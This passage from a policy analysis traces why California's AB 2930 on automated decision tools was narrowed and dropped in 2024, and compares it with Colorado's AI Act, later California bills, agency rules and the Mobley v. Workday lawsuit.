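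The figures for the courts and the privacy agency are the most useful, because those bodies broke down their own costs. The figure for local agencies looks much too high. At $10 million a year each, just 100 agencies would reach $1 billion. But the courts expected to cover the whole state trial court system for $14.7 million, and a small town or water district would have far fewer tools to assess. In May, Assembly Appropriations Committee staff had estimated the cost for all local agencies at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Neither committee had counted the tools in use.

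An apparent earlier draft of the August analysis also put the privacy agency's costs in the tens of millions of dollars a year, several times the agency's own estimate. The staff had very little information to work with, but a large and uncertain cost was still hard to defend in 2024. The state's Legislative Analyst expected deficits in the tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, and the new budget had already cut $97 million from the trial courts.

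### The August cuts

On August 15 the committee passed the bill 4–2 after removing most of it. The committee cut housing, education, utilities, health care, financial services and criminal justice from the bill's coverage, along with several smaller areas such as legal services and voting. State and local agencies no longer counted as deployers or developers. The committee also removed the Attorney General, local public attorneys and the privacy agency as enforcers, leaving only the Civil Rights Department to enforce the bill. It deleted the $10,000 administrative fine and the duty to provide assessments on request.

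The amended bill mainly covered private employers. A company would still have had to assess software it used to rank job applicants, but a city using the same software to hire clerks would not. The bill still mentioned decisions about government benefits and penalties. Because it no longer covered government agencies, this could have applied only where a private company made such decisions, for instance as a contractor running a benefits program.

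Consumer Reports and its allies, which included labor groups, had wanted the bill to leave out the management of existing employees but keep its housing, credit and health care provisions. The California Nurses Association had also wanted the management of existing employees left out. The committee did the opposite, removing the housing, credit and health care provisions and keeping pay, promotion, termination and automated task allocation.

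Cost explains only part of the amendments. Removing public agencies and the privacy agency's role eliminated almost all the expenses on the staff's list, and the committee's revised analysis estimated costs only for the Civil Rights Department. But banks, landlords and private hospitals would have paid for their own assessments, so removing them saved the state only the cost of handling complaints about them, which nobody estimated separately. Their removal fits better with the exemptions that the finance, insurance and health care industries had requested. The committee did not publish its reasons, so it is unclear how much those requests influenced it.

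The privacy agency's warning is an even weaker explanation. The committee removed the agency's power under the bill, although the agency had asked for more. The agency's draft rules also covered employment, so many private employers would still have faced two sets of requirements.

### What the last amendments restored

The August 15 version let the Civil Rights Department sue but gave it no express power to investigate or to see an assessment. Bauer-Kahan fixed this with amendments on August 28. Companies would again have had to provide an assessment within 30 days of the department's request, and the assessments would again have been exempt from the public records law. The amendments did not restore the areas, agencies or other enforcers the committee had removed.

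They did not bring back the daily fine either. If an employer ignored a request for an assessment, the department would have had to sue the employer. It could have won a court order and its legal costs, but no penalty unless the violation involved discrimination.

The new version also changed the definition of a tool again, to cover scores, classifications and recommendations from statistical modeling or data analytics as well as from AI. The bill could therefore have applied to an employer that ranked applicants with an ordinary statistical formula. The definition excluded spam filters, antivirus software, calculators and databases, which addressed some of the business groups' complaints about trivial uses.

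Two further clauses seem to have been meant for labor and civil-rights groups. One preserved employees' rights under other laws, employment contracts and collective bargaining agreements. The other made clear that the bill did not authorize any use of automated decisions that another law restricted or banned. It also partly addressed Appropriations staff's concern that the bill might permit otherwise illegal discrimination.

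The amendments came so late that the Senate first had to suspend Joint Rule 61, which sets the Legislature's deadlines. It did so by 31 votes to 9, three days before the session ended. The 31 senators were still willing to make time for the bill, but the vote was on procedure, so they didn't necessarily all support it.

### Why the bill was dropped

The only entry for August 31 in the Legislature's bill history is "Ordered to inactive file at the request of Senator Umberg." Thomas Umberg chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee and had voted for the bill in July. His request is consistent with CalMatters' report that Bauer-Kahan withdrew the bill, because as an Assembly member she couldn't make a motion in the Senate herself. A bill on the inactive file can sometimes return later in a session, but the two-year session ended that night.

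CalMatters attributed the withdrawal to the Senate committee's decision to narrow the bill to employment. This is the most direct explanation available, and it makes sense because Bauer-Kahan had worked for two years on a law covering many parts of life, and passing the smaller bill might have made it harder to persuade lawmakers to return to the subject. But she spent two weeks improving the bill after the committee made its cuts on August 15. She had little reason to prepare the August 28 version if the cuts alone had made the bill not worth passing.

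She also knew by August 28 that the bill's scope would not grow again that year. California's constitution bars either house from passing a bill until its final text has been public for 72 hours. The August 28 version could therefore pass on August 31 at the earliest, and any further amendment would have missed the deadline. For three days before she withdrew the bill, the choice was between an employment bill and no bill. CalMatters' explanation does not by itself explain the timing, which requires some further cause, such as a failed attempt to find votes or a late change of mind.

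Because the Senate had amended the bill, the Assembly would have had to approve the new version after a Senate vote. Bloomberg Law reported that the bill went to the inactive file about 15 minutes before adjournment, which left almost no chance of completing both steps. By then the request may have been little more than a formality. But the lack of time doesn't explain why the Senate had not voted earlier that day, when it was considering other bills.

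The bill may have been dropped because it lacked the 21 votes it needed in the Senate. Its opponents had lobbied heavily, and the August cuts did not win many of them over. The lists of opponents in the Senate's two August floor analyses are identical except that the California Credit Union League is missing from the second. Banks, insurers and hospitals stayed on the list even though the bill no longer covered their decisions about customers and patients. As employers, they still had a reason to object. But the lists may have been out of date, since the second analysis reprinted a statement from Bauer-Kahan about housing and criminal sentencing, which the committee had removed from the bill two weeks earlier.

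CalChamber's final position is uncertain for the same reason. CalMatters' legislative database lists it as an opponent at the July 2 hearing, but it is not on the August 28 list. Its absence is poor evidence that it had dropped its opposition, because the written list for the July hearing also omitted it. There is no record of a deal.

Few unions supported the bill, which may have mattered more once it dealt mainly with employment. The August 28 list of supporters includes only one union, a local of the American Federation of Musicians. Neither the California Nurses Association nor SEIU California, a large union that had offered conditional support in April, is on it. Democratic senators would have had less reason to defy business opponents for an employment bill that the big unions had not asked for. This is an inference from the lists, and no senator is on record giving it as a reason.

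Cost is a less likely reason for the final decision. The largest expenses were removed on August 15, and the remaining estimate for the Civil Rights Department did not change on August 28. Overlap with pending rules was still a problem and gave senators an argument for waiting for the agencies' rules, but it was no worse on August 31 than in July.

The best-documented reasons Bauer-Kahan dropped the bill are the cuts, which made it less valuable to her, and the late amendments, which left only one day to pass it. The public record doesn't show how many senators would have voted for it, or whether party leaders, the governor's office or a particular lobbyist asked her to stop.

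## Colorado's AI Act and California's later rules as tests of the arguments

Four days before the California Assembly passed AB 2930, Colorado enacted a law much like it. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, on May 17, 2024. Bauer-Kahan's bills had helped inspire the act, and California Senate staff noted that many of its provisions were also in hers. The act could have shown within a few years whether such duties were workable for companies, but Colorado postponed it and then replaced it before it took effect.

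### How the two texts compared

| | AB 2930, July 2024 | Colorado's SB 24-205 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Stop offering or using a tool if an assessment finds a reasonable risk of discrimination, until someone mitigates it | Use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination |
| Areas | Jobs, education, housing, utilities, health care, finance, criminal justice, government benefits, voting and others | Jobs, education, housing, health care, finance, insurance, legal services and essential government services |
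| Small deployers | Under 55 employees: no assessments or governance program, unless the tool affected more than 999 people in a year | Under 50 employees: no assessments or risk program, if they use the tool as intended and do not train it on their own data |
| Contesting a decision | Alternative process, only if the decision rests solely on the tool and an alternative is feasible | Appeal of any adverse decision, with human review if feasible |
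| Trade secrets | Developer may withhold them but must disclose that it is doing so and why | Deployer may withhold them but must tell the consumer and explain why |
| Cybersecurity tools | Exempt | Exempt unless they are a substantial factor in a consequential decision |
| Enforcement | Attorney General, local public attorneys, Civil Rights Department and privacy agency | Attorney General only |

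Colorado's duty of reasonable care was milder than California's ban. A Colorado employer whose assessment showed that its hiring tool passed women at half the rate of men could have kept using the tool while taking reasonable steps. If the employer had followed the act's rules on assessments and notices, a court would have presumed that it had taken reasonable care. But it would have had to notify the Attorney General of any discrimination within 90 days of discovering it.

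A job applicant rejected by a recruiter who had read a software ranking could have appealed under Colorado's AI Act, but would have had no right to an alternative process under AB 2930.

Colorado's act had a single enforcer, which the California trade associations had asked for, and no automatic ban. Companies still fought it, which suggests that giving AB 2930 a single enforcer and removing its automatic ban would not have ended their opposition.

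### Why Colorado replaced its act

Polis signed the 2024 act with reservations, and lawmakers spent two years trying to change it. They agreed on no substantive changes in the 2025 regular session, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025). Polis then called a special session, where lawmakers again failed to reach a compromise and only moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that he expected high costs for state and local governments as well as for businesses. California's appropriations staff had the same worry about AB 2930.

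In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the act was unconstitutional, and the US Department of Justice intervened on its side. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026) reports that on April 27 a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the act. Lawmakers introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. The 2024 act will therefore never take effect, and the new one takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026).

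The lawsuit may have sped up the replacement, but it was probably not the main cause. The new bill followed recommendations from a work group that Polis had convened the previous fall, months before xAI sued. The order came less than a month after the complaint, so it is weak evidence about whether the act would have survived a full trial.

SB 26-189 drops the duty of reasonable care. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes a shift from governance programs and impact assessments to disclosures, explanations, correction and human review. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, gives the details. Developers must tell deployers a tool's purpose, its known limits and the kinds of data used to train it. Deployers must notify people before using a tool in a consequential decision. If the outcome is bad for someone, deployers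 have 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language, and to tell the person how to request a meaningful human review. People can also correct wrong data.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the new act. Until 2030, companies will have 60 days to fix a violation before they face a penalty, unless it was deliberate or repeated. When someone sues over discrimination under the state's other laws, the act divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault. That partly answers the California associations' complaint that a developer cannot foresee everything its customers will do with a tool.

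Lawyers and trade groups disagree about how much Colorado gave up. CCIA, in an August 2026 alert to California legislators, called the new act "a substantial retreat". PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the act moved the focus from the technology to its effects on people. Each description fits a different part of the law. Colorado kept the rights to notice, explanation and correction, and its human review is wider than the alternative process in AB 2930. It dropped the requirement that companies look for discrimination, the center of California's 2024 dispute.

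The new act still places some duties on industries that had sought exemptions from AB 2930. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January banks must disclose their use of AI in decisions about customers. They must also show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or an account.

Colorado has not yet settled which tools its new act covers, either. The act applies to those that "materially influence" a decision, meaning that their effect is more than trivial. The Attorney General's draft rules of August 11, 2026 offer a low and a high threshold for this. A lender's score with a weight of 45 percent would presumably pass the basic test, while one with a weight of 2 percent might not. AB 2930's negotiators had the same trouble with "controlling" and "substantial" factors, and two more years of work in Colorado have only narrowed the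 problem.

As of early December 2026, neither Colorado act is in force. The Attorney General scheduled a hearing on the draft rules for October 26. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended because of xAI's case. LawFuel (2026) also considered it an open question whether the new act would survive a challenge under federal law. Companies may therefore have duties from January 1 before anyone can enforce them.

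No company ever had to perform AB 2930's duties, so this history does not prove they were unworkable, as is often claimed. Technology companies warned that the 2024 act would drive businesses out of Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026), but that prediction was never tested. There are no compliance costs to compare with the estimates and no assessments to read. The history does show that such duties were hard to defend politically. Even Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both the 2024 law and its replacement, called the 2024 law "pretty aggressive" in an interview quoted in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

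### AB 1018, the second attempt in California

Bauer-Kahan returned in 2025 with AB 1018, which at first was stronger than AB 2930. Its early versions let people appeal a tool's results and included the independent audits and wider opt-out that supporters had failed to win in 2024. A large union, SEIU California, also supported the new bill from the start, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) lists it as a sponsor alongside TechEquity Action.

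The Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50 votes to 16 on June 2, 2025, almost the same margin as for AB 2930. The bill then cleared two Senate committees. But on September 12, hours before the session closed for the year, Bauer-Kahan postponed it until 2026. CalMatters reported that she wanted more time to talk with Governor Gavin Newsom and more than 70 opponents. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributed the delay partly to the tech industry's concerns. AB 1018 had stronger union support, which AB 2930 may have needed, but that was not enough to get it passed in 2025.

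In August 2026 Bauer-Kahan removed the impact assessments and audits from AB 1018. The Orange County Business Council acknowledged "meaningful improvements" in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) but still opposed the bill because it added another layer of rules and exposed companies to lawsuits. The August 28 text, reproduced in CalMatters Digital Democracy's *AB 1018*, also appears to leave the Attorney General as the only enforcer. By then the bill looked a lot like Colorado's new act. It required deployers to give notice, explain decisions that went against someone, and let people correct their data and appeal. Deployers with 25 employees or fewer were exempt only from the correction and appeal duties.

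The exceptions added late to the bill were large. The August text excused employers from explaining a rejection when a tool had sorted résumés by "bona fide occupational qualifications", roughly the genuine requirements of the job. If that exception covered the earlier example of an employer whose software ranks 300 résumés, the applicant in 250th place could have appealed but would have had no right to know why they ranked so low. The bill also excluded generative AI systems not intended or advertised for evaluating people in such decisions. A manager who pasted the résumés into an ordinary chatbot would probably have been outside the bill, although the June 2024 version of AB 2930 covered that case.

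None of this persuaded the trade associations. In CCIA's alert, which CalChamber led, their first concern was that the bill covered tools that merely assist people as well as those that replace them, an argument they had made in 2024. Their second priority was to eliminate the notices and the rights to correct and appeal. They also wanted a 60-day right to cure and a ban on local rules.

The associations' second demand is better evidence of what they would have accepted in 2024. Much of their case that year was about the assessments, but after those were removed, they opposed telling people about the tools and letting them contest the results. They may have had good reasons, since a large employer would have had to change its systems and handle many appeals. But a bill limited to notices would probably not have satisfied them in 2024 either.

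The associations called Colorado "a warning, not a roadmap" and described its new act as an untested experiment. The act is untested, but that is not evidence that it will fail. Colorado's lawmakers also had an advantage over Bauer-Kahan, because a stricter law was about to take effect there and companies had reason to accept a milder one. In California, if AB 1018 failed, there would be no new law on the subject.

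The bill failed in much the same way as AB 2930. Bauer-Kahan again made her last amendments on August 28, so the 72-hour rule again prevented a final vote before August 31. On August 30, the Senate placed the bill among those ready for a final vote. *Assembly Daily Summary* (Sepulveda, 2026) lists no action on it on August 31 or September 1, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records it as dead because it missed the deadline. Without a vote, there is no way to tell whether it had a majority.

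### The workplace law that passed

In 2026, Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated tool to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies mainly on a tool must have a person corroborate its output, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The employer must then notify the employee and, on request, describe the employee data it used.

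The Electronic Frontier Foundation had opposed AB 2930 and argued for separate bills in each field. *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026) lists the new law, SB 947, among the group's wins for the year. SB 947 also fits the request by Consumer Reports and its allies for separate workplace rules, and is good evidence that a narrow bill could become law where a general one could not.

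The result also depended on who backed the bills. Unions had pressed Newsom to sign nine AI bills and said that his choices would affect their support if he ran for president. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that he signed seven. Tenants and loan applicants have no comparable organization, so narrow bills on housing or credit might not pass as easily. SB 947's rules cover discipline and firing but not hiring, which supplied much of the evidence for AB 2930, and they do not require employers to test tools for discrimination.

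### What the two agencies adopted

California's agencies issued their own rules while legislation stalled. The Civil Rights Department's employment regulations, which took effect on October 1, 2025, apply the Fair Employment and Housing Act to any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. They therefore cover a recruiter's ranking software even if the recruiter makes the final decision, as AB 2930 would have. Employers must keep the tool's data for four years, and a vendor that screens applicants for an employer can count as its agent.

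The regulations do not require an impact assessment, a notice or an explanation. They still encourage testing, because a court may consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias, how well and how recently it did so, and what it did about the results. An employer that finds women passing at half the rate of men and does nothing has created evidence against itself, but an employer that never tested also has a weak defense. The trade associations had feared that plaintiffs would use assessments in court, and under these regulations plaintiffs can also use an employer's failure to test.

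In 2024 Google suggested that lawmakers adapt existing civil-rights law to AI, and the department later did something close to that for employment. The regulations also keep individuals' right to sue under the Fair Employment and Housing Act, but they don't help people who are turned down for an apartment or a loan.

The privacy agency's rules cover more areas (jobs, housing, education, lending and health care) but fewer tools. The agency adopted them in July 2025 and they took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. People will get a notice before a business uses a tool and can ask how the tool reached a decision. They can also opt out, unless the business lets them appeal to a person with the power to change the result.

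These duties apply only if a tool replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. A tool that ranks applicants is outside the rules if the recruiter understands the ranking, looks at other information and has the authority to depart from the ranking. Business groups had asked for this limit in AB 2930, and the supporters' worry about rubber-stamping applies here too. The agency tried to prevent rubber-stamping by defining what counts as real human involvement. Whether the agency can tell a careful recruiter from one who approves every ranking will depend on how it investigates.

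The agency also requires risk assessments, which companies must finish by the end of 2027 for tools already in use. These assessments concern privacy risks and do not require companies to compare results by race or sex. They also do not lead to anything like AB 2930's ban on using a tool until a risk is mitigated. It was reasonable to fear that the bill and the agency's rules would overlap, but the adopted rules would have duplicated less of AB 2930 than the 2024 drafts suggested.

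### *Mobley v. Workday*

A federal lawsuit against Workday, which supported AB 2930 at the bill's first hearing, bears directly on the claim that existing law was enough. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and all of them had turned him down. Workday denies that its software discriminates.

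On July 12, 2024, ten days after the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on AB 2930, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers if its software did their screening. She rejected Mobley's theory that the company was an employment agency and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she let the age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The group could be very large, since Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. In July 2025 Lin extended the case to applicants screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had bought.

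These rulings support Google and CalChamber's view of how far existing law reaches. Mobley was able to sue under federal statutes written long before such software existed, and those statutes may apply to the vendor as well as the employer. But the rulings concern who can sue and on what grounds, and none found that the software had discriminated.

The case also supports Bauer-Kahan's reply that people need more information. Mobley could not see how the software had scored him or how often it passed applicants of different ages. As part of his evidence that a machine had rejected him, he cited an application that he sent at 12:55 a.m. and the employer turned down at 1:50 a.m. More than two years after he sued, the court was still deciding which applicants could join him. AB 2930 would have given him notice of the tool and a summary of its latest assessment before the employer decided on his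 application.
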